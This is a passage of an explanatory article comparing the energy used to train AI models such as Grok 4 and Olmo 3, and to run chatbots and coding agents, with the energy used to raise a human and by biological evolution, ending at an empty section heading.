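# The energy cost of intelligence: AI training compared with human development and biological evolution

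## What is being compared, and in what units

These comparisons set the electricity used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model against two biological quantities, the food energy that one person consumes while growing up and the solar energy that living things captured over the billions of years in which humans evolved. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, appealed to both in February 2026 when he said that it takes a lot of energy to "train a human" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*, 2026). A large training run, meaning one continuous process that sets a model's internal numbers from data, uses far more energy than a childhood and far less than was available to evolution. Either AI or biology can therefore look wasteful, depending on which biological quantity is used.

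### Energy, power and computation

Energy is the capacity to do work or give off heat, and its unit is the joule (J). A 10-watt light bulb uses 3,000 J in five minutes. Electricity bills measure energy in kilowatt-hours (kWh), each equal to 3.6 million joules. An average American household uses about 29 kWh a day, according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI. That is roughly 100 million joules.

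Power is the rate at which energy flows, measured in watts, or joules (J) per second. A modern television draws about 100 watts however long it runs, but the energy it uses adds up over time, to 6,000 J in a minute and 2.9 million J in eight hours. Reports about data centres usually give power, in gigawatts (billions of watts), while the energy used by a training run is a total in joules. Converting between the two requires knowing how long the machines ran. One gigawatt for twelve days is about 10¹⁵ J.

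Computation is a third quantity, usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as multiplying 3.7 by 2.4. Recent training runs for the most capable models take around 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Ostrovsky. If every person on Earth did one operation per second, that many would take about 400 million years. A chatbot's reply takes roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP, so one such run uses as much computation as a trillion replies. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the rate of computation, just as watts measure the rate of energy use in joules per second.

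The number of joules needed per FLOP depends on the hardware. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) report that Ironwood, Google's newest AI chip at the time, was 30 times as energy-efficient as the first such chip Google offered to the public. Converting computation into energy therefore requires specifying the machine. The conversion is harder for animals because neurons do not perform floating-point operations.

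The numbers in this subject differ so widely that powers of ten are the only convenient way to write them. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10³ is a thousand and 10⁶ is a million. Dividing one power of ten by another means subtracting the exponents. The top of a range from 10³⁰ to 10³² is a hundred times its bottom, though the range can look narrow when written this way.

| Budget | Energy in joules |
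|---|---|
| One childhood, brain only | 10¹⁰ |
| One large training run of 2025 | 10¹⁵ |
| All photosynthesis since life began | 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Later sections derive these figures. The middle row rests on Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a model xAI released in July 2025; Epoch AI warns that its inputs come largely from vague company statements. *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution*, by the roboticist Alan Winfield, gives an estimate at the low end of the bottom row. The childhood and the training run differ by five orders of magnitude, and the training run and photosynthesis differ by at least fifteen. Even a thirtyfold error in any row would not change the ranking.

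### Gradient descent and natural selection

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which consist of simple units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a number, called its weight, that sets how strongly one unit influences another. Training adjusts the weights using examples. Inference is the use of the trained model to produce answers, as when someone asks a chatbot to plan a trip. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first and most resource-intensive stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

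Models are trained by gradient descent, which repeats one loop a very large number of times. A language model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. (USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide for the US Congress from its commission on China, splits "unbelievable" into "un", "believe" and "able".) The training software computes an error by comparing the prediction with the actual next token. It then works out, for every weight at once, how the error would change if that weight rose slightly. These slopes form the gradient, and the software moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Suppose a toy network multiplies its input by a single weight of 2. If the input is 3 and the right answer is 9, the output is 6 and the squared error is 9. The slope of the error is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18, so with a step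 size of 0.01 the weight rises by 0.18 to 2.18. The output becomes 6.54 and the squared error falls to about 6.05. A large model has billions of weights, which The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a University of Houston series, likens to knobs that all affect one another. Backpropagation makes the calculation practical by starting from the error and working backwards through the layers. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams demonstrated its power in 1986.

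Natural selection changes a population with no such calculation. It requires three things, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in the 1970s and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* reviews: individuals vary, some variants leave more offspring than others, and offspring tend to resemble their parents. A textbook chapter, University of Minnesota Libraries' *Mechanisms of Evolution*, gives the example of a beetle population that is 90% green and 10% brown. Birds spot the green beetles more easily, and the surviving brown beetles have brown young. Some generations later, 70% of the population is brown. If a drought leaves every beetle undersized, however, the population has not evolved, because the change is not inherited and the next generation grows to normal size once food returns. New variants arise by mutation, a change in DNA that happens regardless of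 whether it would be useful, but those that help their carriers reproduce are more likely to spread. Over many generations, this process can turn a light-sensitive patch into an eye.

### Search and its price

Search here means generating candidates, testing them and keeping those that do better. In natural selection, the candidates are organisms and the test is survival and reproduction. A programmer could train a neural network in a similar way. In a 2012 lecture, *The backpropagation algorithm*, Hinton described changing one weight at random, as a mutation would, running the network on a representative set of cases, and keeping the change if performance improves. Each decision about a single weight takes several runs through the network. According to Hinton, backpropagation is more efficient by a factor of the number of weights, or nine orders of magnitude for a model with a billion weights.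 That figure does not apply to evolution, because a population of animals tests many mutations at once, while Hinton's example tests one at a time.

Winfield calculates the energy used in a search by artificial evolution as E = g × p × e, where g is the number of generations, p the population size and e the energy needed to simulate and test one candidate. His example is a simple robot controller with perhaps 100 artificial neurons. A population of 100 over 1,000 generations requires 100,000 tests, which a desktop workstation completes in about ten hours using 9 million joules (2.5 kWh), or only about 90 J per test. Winfield also expects e to rise steeply for more complex creatures, because they have more neurons to simulate and take longer to test.

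### The accounting boundary

Calculating total energy use first requires an accounting boundary, the rule that settles which energy counts towards the result. Analysts who assess the environmental footprint of products call this the system boundary. *System boundary* (Haverkamp, 2026) explains that results depend heavily on where the boundary lies, and that the purpose of the study determines where it should lie.

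Google's measurements show how much the choice of boundary can matter, even for one typed question. For the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant in May 2025, Elsworth and colleagues found that the AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours, about 500 J. Ordinary processors and memory added 0.06 watt-hours, idle machines on standby 0.02, and cooling and other overheads 0.02, for a total of 0.24 watt-hours (864 J), or 1.7 times the figure for the chips alone. They also report a figure of 0.10 watt-hours, but it counts only the chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres, so the 2.4-fold gap between 0.10 and 0.24 reflects a change of sample as well as a change of boundary. None of these figures includes training. Ostrovsky includes a share of the energy for developing the model and arrives at about 0.6 watt-hours (2,160 J) for a 100-word message to a free chatbot. The two totals also cover different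 services and different prompts, so the boundary explains only part of the difference.

Everyday comparisons also depend on which energy is counted. Ostrovsky likens the training of Grok 4 to a year's energy for a town of 4,000 Americans. Epoch AI reached its per-person figure by dividing all the energy that the United States consumes, including by factories and vehicles, by the population. A household uses about 29 kWh of electricity a day, or 3.8 × 10¹⁰ J a year, so 10¹⁵ J would supply about 26,000 households with electricity for a year. Both comparisons are sound, but they give different impressions of how much energy that is.

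People who compare brains with machines disagree about where to draw the boundary, that is, which energy to count. A reader commenting on the forum post *No, human brains are not much more efficient than computers* argued that the gut's inefficiency should not count against the brain, since the inefficiency of solar panels does not count against the computer chip they power. For a comparison with the evolution of the brain, the same reader would add to AI's side the energy that computer scientists' brains use while they design the next model. Both suggestions are defensible. The rows of the table above also use different boundaries. The childhood figure leaves out the rest of the body, the training figure includes the data centre's cooling, and the photosynthesis figure includes even the plants that no human ancestor ate.

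### Three questions that run together

Once the boundary is fixed, the energy each process used can be worked out by measurement and arithmetic, though the answer can still be rough. For example, Winfield's photosynthesis total is the energy that living things captured. He treats it as an upper limit on what powered evolution because some of that energy ended up in deposits of oil and gas.

It is much harder to say how much of that energy was needed. Winfield also made a minimal estimate that counts only a chain of ancestral populations leading to humans, and it is nearly nine orders of magnitude below his total for photosynthesis. He concludes that we cannot know where the true figure lies between the two, because species shape one another's surroundings. Human ancestors ate plants, for example, and many of those plants relied on insects. AI's energy use also includes energy that later proves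 unnecessary. Google cut the energy for its median Gemini prompt 33-fold in the year to May 2025, mostly through better models, so most of the energy a typical prompt used a year earlier was due to the methods of the time.

Even an exact figure for the energy evolution used would not show how much a different process needs, because the energy one method requires sets no minimum for another, as Hinton's two ways of training the same network illustrate. Winfield thought that AI almost certainly need not repeat natural evolution from scratch, although he expected artificial evolution to take a prohibitive amount of energy. Shulman and Bostrom point out a flaw in the optimists' argument that if a blind process could produce human intelligence, clever engineers should manage it before long. Observers will always find that intelligence arose on their own planet, however unlikely it was to arise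 on any given one. The same flaw affects the energy figures. If intelligence appears on only one Earth-like planet in a million, each success takes, on average, a million planets' worth of sunlight, and we could not infer the other 999,999 planets' share from the fact that intelligence appeared here.

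## How much energy it takes to train an AI model

Developers rarely publish how much electricity a training run used. Outsiders estimate it from the number of chips and the time they ran, with a formula of five factors:

energy = chip-hours × peak chip power × other hardware × cooling and conversion losses × average load

A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, and peak power is the most power the chip is rated to draw. "Other hardware" is a multiplier that accounts for the ordinary processors, memory and network switches around the AI chips. Another multiplier, power usage effectiveness, accounts for cooling and the losses from converting grid electricity to the voltages that computers need. Average load lowers the total, because chips seldom draw their peak power during training.

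### Grok 4

Epoch AI worked the formula for Grok 4 on the assumption that xAI trained the model on H100s, an Nvidia chip of 2022.

| Input | Value | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 246 million | |
| Peak chip power | 0.7 kW | 172 GWh |
| Other hardware | × 2.03 | 350 GWh |
| Cooling and conversion losses | × 1.2 | 419 GWh |
| Average load | × 0.75 | 315 GWh |

Epoch AI puts the energy used to train Grok 4 at 310 GWh (310 million kWh), or 1.1 × 10¹⁵ J. That is 1.28 kWh per chip-hour, nearly twice what the chip alone could draw. In February 2025, xAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis had the computing power of about 200,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's list of record sites. If xAI had used all of it to train Grok 4, the run would have taken 51 days and drawn an average of about 256 megawatts (MW).

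Epoch AI estimates that the training run took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Dividing that by the energy used gives roughly 4.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule for a large run in 2025.

In theory, an H100 is about three times more efficient. It can perform up to 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, where each number takes up 16 binary digits. At 700 watts, that is 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. Supporting hardware and cooling explain part of the gap, and the rest comes from chips waiting for data.

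Epoch AI's two estimates are in tension if xAI used 16-bit arithmetic. Running at the same 16-bit peak for 246 million hours, H100s would do 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP means that they achieved 57% of their peak. This is high compared with the 15 to 35% that Denain and Wu (2026) assume for the main stage of training in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, although their range is for the H800, a variant with slower memory and connections. If xAI used 8-bit arithmetic, the chip's peak is twice as high, at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, and 57% becomes 29%, which is within that range. If it used 16-bit arithmetic throughout, the true rate may be closer to 2 or 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule.

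### How uncertain the estimate is

The least certain input is the number of chip-hours. Epoch AI estimated it from what it knew about the previous model, Grok 3, and an assumption about how far xAI had scaled up. Any error in the chip-hours carries over into the total.

The other four inputs are easier to check, because one research group has measured the power its own chips drew. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the energy used to train Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI. The group recorded the power draw of each H100 at intervals of less than a second. The final training runs took 1.49 million chip-hours and used 1.95 GWh (7.0 × 10¹² J), or 1.31 kWh per chip-hour. At that rate, Grok 4's chip-hours would have used 322 GWh, within 4% of Epoch AI's figure.

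Some of that agreement is luck. Olmo's chips averaged about 90% of their rated power, above the 75% that Epoch AI assumed for Grok 4, but Morrison and colleagues used a smaller multiplier for other hardware, 1.74 instead of 2.03. They took that multiplier from earlier work by Epoch AI, so only the chips' power draw is an independent measurement. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on the footprint of open-source AI, chips typically draw 60 to 80% of their rated power. For the same number of chip-hours, Grok 4's estimate would be about 220 GWh with the lowest of these figures for power draw and multiplier, and about 380 GWh with the highest.

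Larger runs may well have taken place since Grok 4's, which was still the largest known run on Epoch AI's list in September 2026. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that developers have not disclosed the full computation or energy behind several recent leading models. The well-documented runs are far smaller. All the final runs for Olmo 3 together used about 1/160 as much energy as Grok 4's run.

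The newest documented case is an open Swiss model, described in the October 2026 technical report *Apertus 1.5*. Its logged training runs used about 1.1 GWh (4 × 10¹² J), based on about 2 million chip-hours at an assumed 560 watts per chip and excluding cooling and idle time. The figure is low partly because the developers continued training an existing model, Apertus 1.0. Training that model from scratch had taken about 5 GWh, which counts toward the total energy needed to produce the newer model's abilities.

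### How fast the energy is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Energy use has grown more slowly because leading AI chips do about 40% more computation per joule each year (26% for a broader set of chips), according to Epoch AI. Dividing 5 by 1.4 gives energy growth of about 3.6 times a year. Multiplying the annual growth in the largest runs' power draw (2.2-fold) by the annual growth in their length (26 to 50%) gives a similar estimate of 2.8 to 3.3 times a year.

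It is unclear whether the trend continued after Grok 4. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies in 2025 that did not have enough computing power to expand the main stage of training while also running experiments and serving users.

By 2026, AI companies had sites big enough for a much larger run than Grok 4's. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, the successor to the site where xAI trained Grok 4, had at least 830 MW of server power in June 2026. A run that used all of that power for 100 days would take about 1,800 GWh (6.5 × 10¹⁵ J), assuming the same multipliers for cooling and load as for Grok 4. That is nearly six times Grok 4's total.

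Newer chips would also do more computation per joule. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather writes in Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* that Nvidia's B300, at its lowest precision, uses about a quarter as much energy per operation as an H100. That would raise Grok 4's rate to perhaps 1.7 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, though each operation would be less precise.

Data centres show the same pattern of growth. Since 2024, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power has doubled every ten. This means computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year and power 2.3-fold. The ratio between the two is again about 1.4, the yearly gain in chip efficiency. Worldwide, AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts (GW) of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing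 power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Epoch AI forecasts that the largest single training runs will draw 4 to 16 GW in 2030. Over 100 days, such a run would use 3.5 × 10¹⁶ to 1.4 × 10¹⁷ J, roughly 30 to 120 times the energy used to train Grok 4. The forecast extrapolates from past trends and does not model in detail whether anyone could supply that much power to one run.

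### Experiments and failed runs

Everything so far concerns the final training run, which produces the released model. Before that run, developers test designs and mixtures of data on smaller models, generate synthetic training text and abandon runs that go wrong. This trial and error takes most of the computing budget.

Denain and Wu estimated how much of AI developers' spending on research computing goes to final training runs. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose this spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared it with the cost of the final runs, which they estimated from each model's FLOP and the rental price of chips. Final runs came to 22.6% of the spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. An earlier estimate put OpenAI's share in 2024 at 9.6%, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a guess about the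 Hailuo models and drops to 12.2% without them.

Spending is an imperfect measure of energy use because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, and an idle chip costs as much to rent but draws less power. At Olmo 3's scale the difference was slight. Morrison and colleagues found that development took 82.2% of chip-hours and 80.9% of the chips' energy, excluding the generation of synthetic data. With synthetic data included, the project used about 12.3 GWh, or 4.4 × 10¹³ J. Final runs account for 1.9 GWh of that, or about a sixth. Converting the paper's emissions figures back into electricity gives about 8.3 GWh for development and 2.0 GWh for synthetic data.

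Development accounted for only about half of the computation in the group's earlier models. Its share rose because modern training has more stages, and each stage has its own settings to try. Experiments and failures took 68.5% of the chip-hours in pretraining, the long first stage, and 97.5% in the next stage, where the team tested many mixtures of selected data.

Reinforcement learning, one of the newer stages, also makes training harder to separate from inference, because the model learns from its own attempts at problems. Software checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Olmo 3's reasoning models wrote more than 10,000 tokens per attempt on average. Generating these attempts took 87% of the energy used in the stages specific to the 32-billion-weight reasoning model, while the chips that updated the weights were idle about three-quarters of the time. Those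 stages used 98 MWh, which was 17 times as much as the equivalent stages for the ordinary chat version but only about 5% of the energy of all the final runs.

If Grok 4's final run accounted for 10 to 23% of xAI's effort, as final runs did at the three companies above, developing the model took between 5 × 10¹⁵ and 1.2 × 10¹⁶ J. xAI has not published the information needed to check this estimate.

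Another way to estimate energy use is to start from a company's total power capacity, which requires no guess about any single model. OpenAI has disclosed that its capacity grew from 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) concludes from reported figures that the company split its 2025 computing about evenly between research and inference. At the average of those two capacities, 1.25 GW, running everything at full power for the year's 8,760 hours would have used 11 terawatt-hours (TWh, each a billion kWh). The half for research would be 5.5 TWh. If capacity instead grew by a steady percentage each month, the average would be lower and the research half would be 4.9 TWh.

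OpenAI's research and training in 2025 therefore used at most about 5 TWh, or 2 × 10¹⁶ J. At the 75% load that Epoch AI assumed for Grok 4, the total would be nearer 1.4 × 10¹⁶ J, about 12 times the energy of Grok 4's final run. The total covers a year's work on every model the company was developing, including ones it never released. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that the disclosed capacity probably leaves out the machines Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Those machines do inference, so including them would hardly change the research half.

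Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) reports an estimate by the International Energy Agency (IEA) that AI-focused data centres used 155 TWh in 2025. Training Grok 4 used 0.2% of that, and the article concludes that inference probably uses most of AI's electricity. One final training run is too little evidence for this, because it leaves out other developers' runs and all the experiments. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training, experiments and inference each use a third of AI power.

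### The energy of making the chips

A fuller count would include the energy used to make the chips, but no sound figure in joules exists because manufacturers do not disclose one. Morrison and colleagues roughly estimate the carbon emissions instead. They attribute 4,251 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent to Olmo 3, of which manufacturing accounts for 172 tonnes, or 4%. They assume that a chip lasts four years, which gives 13 grams per chip-hour. At that rate, Grok 4's 246 million chip-hours would add about 3,200 tonnes, equal to 2% of the 154,000 tonnes that Epoch AI estimates for the run's electricity. Carbon emissions do not convert neatly into energy, because factories and data centres use different power sources. But even if the estimate were several times too low, manufacturing would change the total less than the uncertainty in Grok 4's chip-hours does.

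### Energy per answer and per agent task

Each use of a trained model adds a little to its total energy use. The best measurement for a chatbot is still Google's 0.24 watt-hours for the median Gemini prompt. Elsworth and colleagues ranked Google's models by average energy per prompt, found the model that handled the middle prompt in that ranking, and used that model's average. The figure therefore describes ordinary requests to one model and can't be used to estimate the energy of long ones. It also excludes the energy used by the user's device and internet connection.

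Other measurements vary widely, even for a single model. Elsworth and colleagues compare two testing methods that put Llama 3.1, an open model with 70 billion weights, at about 1,000 and 6,200 J per prompt. One possible cause of such differences is batching. A server that handles many prompts at once spreads the energy across them, while some tests run one prompt at a time.

AI agents use far more energy because one typed request can set off dozens of calls to the model. An agent that writes software, for example, runs a command, reads the result and calls the model again, sending it the whole conversation so far each time. *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) analysed a month of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The median session involved 24 calls and about 592,000 tokens. Couch estimated the energy per token by taking Epoch AI's estimate for a very long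 chatbot query and dividing it between reading and writing in proportion to Anthropic's prices, which are five times as high for text the model writes as for text it reads. Couch also followed the price list in counting text the model had already processed as a tenth of new text.

Hausfather logged eight weeks of heavier use in the summer of 2026. The 1,138 typed prompts led to more than 14,000 calls and 3.2 billion tokens, and 96% of those tokens were text the agent was rereading. The central estimate of the energy used is 170 kWh (6 × 10⁸ J), with a range of 70 to 330 kWh.

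| Use | Watt-hours | Joules |
|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini prompt (Elsworth and colleagues) | 0.24 | 864 |
| Agent request with reasoning, chips only (IEA, in Our World in Data) | 50 | 180,000 |
| Median coding session (Couch) | 41 | 150,000 |
| Median coding session (Hausfather) | 600 | 2.2 million |
| Day of coding, several agents at once (Couch) | 1,300 | 4.7 million |
| Average day of agent use (Hausfather) | 3,000 | 11 million |

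The two estimates for coding sessions differ almost fifteenfold, mainly because Hausfather's sessions were much longer, at around ten million tokens each. Per million tokens the estimates are close, at about 69 watt-hours for Couch and 53 for Hausfather. However, they are not independent, because both assume that rereading a token takes a tenth of the energy of reading it for the first time. That ratio comes from Anthropic's prices, and the company has published no energy figures to test it against. Couch tried to check the estimate by scaling the energy per dollar of use up to Anthropic's annual revenue of about $10 billion. This implied 85 MW for inference, close to the minimum of 80 MW that an Epoch AI researcher had suggested.

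AI agents narrow the energy gap between training a model and using it. It would take about 1.3 trillion median Gemini prompts to use as much energy as Grok 4's final training run, but only about 100 million days of agent use like Hausfather's.

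## How much energy it takes to raise a human

The smallest estimate of the energy it takes to raise a person counts only the brain. An adult brain uses about 20 W. Over 20 years, or 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds, that comes to 1.3 × 10¹⁰ J (3,500 kWh), about as much electricity as an average American household uses in four months. Including the whole body raises the total about fivefold, and including the energy used by the farms, schools and homes that a child depends on raises it at least another tenfold.

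### The brain

A constant 20 W is a simplification, because a child's brain does not use energy at the adult rate. *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* (Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues, 2014) estimates the brain's use of glucose, its main fuel, from birth to adulthood. It combines PET scans, which show how fast brain tissue takes up glucose, with MRI scans, which show how much tissue there is. At birth the brain accounts for 35% of a boy's daily energy needs and 39% of a girl's. The share peaks in childhood at 43 to 44% for both. As a share of the energy the body uses at rest, the peak is about 66%, compared with 20 to 25% for an adult.

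Aronoff, Ragin and colleagues (2022) report in *Why do humans undergo an adiposity rebound?* that the brain's glucose use peaks at about age five, at 167 grams a day in boys and 146 in girls, twice the adult amount. Burning a gram of glucose releases about 15,600 J, so a five-year-old's brain runs on 26 to 30 W, more than the standard figure for an adult.

Correcting for age barely changes the 20-year total. A newborn boy needs 518 kilocalories a day (a kilocalorie is 4,184 J), according to Global Health eLearning Center's *Energy (Calorie) Requirements of Infants, Children, and Adults*, and the brain's 35% share of that is about 9 W. If the brain's power rises linearly from 9 W at birth to 28 W at age five, then falls linearly to 14 W at age 20, it averages 18.5 W for the first five years and 21 W for the next fifteen. The total is then 1.3 × 10¹⁰ J, the same as before. If the adult brain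 uses 20 W rather than the 14 W implied by the glucose figures, the total is 1.4 × 10¹⁰ J.

The evidence for this curve is thin. PET exposes people to radiation, so researchers rarely scan healthy children. The only published series from birth to adulthood covered 29 children and 7 adults whom doctors had referred for scans, according to Kuzawa and Blair (2019), in *Is the Energy Demand of the Developing Brain Related to Lifetime Obesity Risk?* Aronoff and colleagues instead used MRI to measure blood flow to the brain in 82 people aged up to 60. Flow peaked at 5.6 years, and they estimated that the brain used 143 grams of glucose a day at that age, close to the PET figure for girls. The peak may be as much as 30% lower when measured by oxygen use, because the brain uses some of its glucose to build new connections instead of burning it.

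A five-year-old's brain is already nearly full-sized, so growth in brain size does not explain the peak. Kuzawa and Blair attribute it mainly to synapses, the connections between neurons. Children form far more synapses than they keep, and the brain later prunes many of them as the child learns. *Approximate Invariance of Metabolic Energy per Synapse during Development in Mammalian Brains* supports this explanation. It found that each synapse uses a roughly constant amount of energy as a brain develops, so more synapses need more energy. The largest exceptions were two regions of the human cortex, where energy use per synapse rose to as much as two or three times the usual level between the ages of about 3 and 15. The rest of the body appears to compensate for the brain's energy use by growing slowly. Kuzawa and colleagues found that children gain weight most slowly at the age when their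 brains use the most glucose.

### Why learning has no meter of its own

The brain uses much of its energy to pump charged atoms across cell membranes. A resting neuron maintains a voltage of 60 to 70 millivolts across its membrane by pumping sodium out and potassium in. When the neuron fires, some of these atoms flow back through the membrane, and the neuron has to pump them back again. Some also leak through when the neuron isn't firing, so it uses energy even at rest.

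Estimates of how the brain's energy is divided differ. Sandberg's *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (2016) attributes 28% to maintaining the resting voltage in neurons, 10% to maintaining it in supporting cells called glia, 13% to firing, and about 1% to releasing and recycling the chemicals that carry signals across synapses. Kuzawa and Blair put firing at roughly half. *Impact of glucose metabolism on the developing brain* attributes 70% to all signalling and 30% to everything else, including the resting voltage. Sandberg's 38% for resting voltages exceeds that 30%, so at least one of these estimates must be wrong.

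None of these budgets has a separate entry for learning. The brain learns largely by changing the strength of its synapses, using the same firing and the same chemicals that it uses to see, move and talk. An AI developer can log the chip-hours of a training run and then stop changing the weights. Olin-Ammentorp (2025) points out in *More than MACs*, a review of brain-inspired computing, that people instead take in information and use it at once, with no separate phases of training and inference. Olin-Ammentorp also argues that the energy counted for any one task should include the brain's upkeep, because a person cannot switch it off. On that basis, the review attributes the brain's full 20 W to speech, which gives 6 J per word at 200 words a minute.

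On the straight-line curve, a child's brain uses about 4 × 10⁹ J more by age 20 than it would at the adult rate, which is a third of the brain's total over that period. The energy used for learning could be more or less than this excess, because the extra synapses also help a child see and keep its balance, and adults keep learning at the adult rate. The full 1.3 × 10¹⁰ J powers 20 years of both learning and using what was learned, in a brain whose basic structure the child inherited.

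### The whole body

Olin-Ammentorp counts the whole body's power use, about 100 W, because the whole body may help gather the information a person learns from. Over 20 years, that comes to 6.3 × 10¹⁰ J (17,500 kWh).

Measurements of children support the round number. FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, lists children's daily energy needs by age, based on studies of 801 boys and 808 girls. A one-year-old boy needs an average of 46 W. By 17, a boy needs 165 W and a girl 121 W. The total up to the 18th birthday, using the infant figures above for the first year, is 5.6 × 10¹⁰ J for boys and 4.8 × 10¹⁰ J for girls. Two more years at the 17-year-old rate bring the average for both sexes to 6.1 × 10¹⁰ J, within 3% of the simple estimate. FAO recommends raising or lowering the figures by 15% from age six for children who are unusually active or inactive, so a child's activity level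 can change the total more than the rounding does.

Anthropologists reached a similar figure by asking how much food adults must find for a child. An essay in the magazine *Natural History* gives Hillard Kaplan's estimate that rearing a child to independence takes 10 to 13 million food calories (kilocalories), or 4.2 to 5.4 × 10¹⁰ J. Discover's *Maternal Instincts*, a profile of the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy, cites the top of the range, 13 million. The FAO figures to age 18 total 11.5 million for girls and 13.4 million for boys.

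The two methods may not measure quite the same thing. *Living with own or husband's mother in the household*, a study of family size, describes Kaplan's figure as a surplus, which suggests that it leaves out food children find for themselves and that the full food budget would be somewhat larger. The difference is probably modest because, according to *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, children in foraging societies cannot feed themselves until they are at least 15, compared with about seven for chimpanzees.

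FAO estimates that only about 1% of the energy a child needs is stored as fat and protein during growth, and the rest keeps the child alive and active. *Daily energy expenditure through the human life course* (Pontzer, Yamada and colleagues, 2021) analysed measurements from 6,421 people in 29 countries. After adjusting for body size and composition, it found that one-year-olds use about 50% more energy than adults, and that the difference disappears by about age 20.

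### Farms, schools and homes

Raising a modern child also takes energy besides food, such as the diesel that runs a tractor or the gas that heats a classroom. An average American household uses 3.8 × 10¹⁰ J of electricity a year. In a family of four, one child's quarter share over 20 years is 1.9 × 10¹¹ J, three times what the child's body uses.

The broadest version gives each child an equal share of all the energy that society uses. The United Nations Statistics Division's *2024 Energy Statistics Pocketbook* (2024) puts the world's total energy supply in 2021 at 612 exajoules (6.12 × 10²⁰ J), or 7.7 × 10¹⁰ J for each of 7.9 billion people. One year's share is therefore larger than the food energy for an entire upbringing, and 20 years' share, 1.5 × 10¹² J, is about 25 times the food energy. Supply has continued to grow, by 1.7% in 2025 according to the Energy Institute's *Global electrification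 reaches tipping point as energy demand hits record highs* (2026), but growth of that size hardly affects the comparison.

An equal share of the world's energy use overstates the energy used to raise a child, because the total also covers steelworks, freight and air travel. Still, only 4% of that share would match the energy in the child's food. An American's share is larger. Epoch AI's comparison of Grok 4's training with a year's energy for a town of 4,000 implies 2.8 × 10¹¹ J per person per year, or 5.6 × 10¹² J over 20 years.

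### Childhoods per training run

Dividing these budgets into the 1.1 × 10¹⁵ J that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4's final training run gives very different answers.

| What counts, over 20 years | Average power | Energy in joules | Number equal to Grok 4's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 20 W | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ | 90,000 |
| Whole body | 100 W | 6.3 × 10¹⁰ | 18,000 |
| Body and world-average energy use | 2,600 W | 1.6 × 10¹² | 700 |
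| Body and US-average energy use | 8,900 W | 5.6 × 10¹² | 200 |

The same training run equals 450 times as many childhoods in the top row as in the bottom one. The last two rows also compare different kinds of energy. National and world totals include the energy that power stations lose as waste heat, while the Grok 4 figure counts only electricity. If gas-fired stations supplied the run at about 50% efficiency, the fuel they burned would equal the energy used in about 1,400 average upbringings or 400 American ones.

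Olin-Ammentorp makes a much closer match, between the energy used in 25 years of human life and the energy needed to train a model with 10 billion weights. At 100 W, the whole body uses 7.9 × 10¹⁰ J over those 25 years. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per weight for each token of text. At the 2 to 4.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule estimated earlier for Grok 4, the body's energy use would train a 10-billion-weight model on 260 to 590 billion tokens, so the match is sound for a lightly trained model.

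Developers now train small models for much longer. The final training runs for the two sizes of Olmo 3, which have 39 billion weights in total, used 1.95 GWh. If both were trained on similar amounts of text, the energy should be roughly proportional to the number of weights, and a 10-billion-weight model would take 0.5 GWh, or 1.8 × 10¹² J. That is 23 times the human figure, or about 570 years of one person's food. Olin-Ammentorp's claim is more than an order of magnitude too low for a model trained like Olmo 3. It is almost right if the human figure is widened to an average person's share of the world's energy over 25 years, which is 1.9 × 10¹² J.

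Such comparisons also go out of date quickly. In 2020, *Physics for Neuromorphic Computing*, by Markovic, Mizrahi and colleagues, contrasted the brain's low energy use with that of a leading language model whose training took 1,000 kWh, as much as a 20 W brain uses in six years. A childhood would have taken more energy than that. Five years later, training Grok 4 used about 310,000 times as much energy as training that model, or as much as one brain would use in 1.8 million years.

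### Everyone who has ever lived

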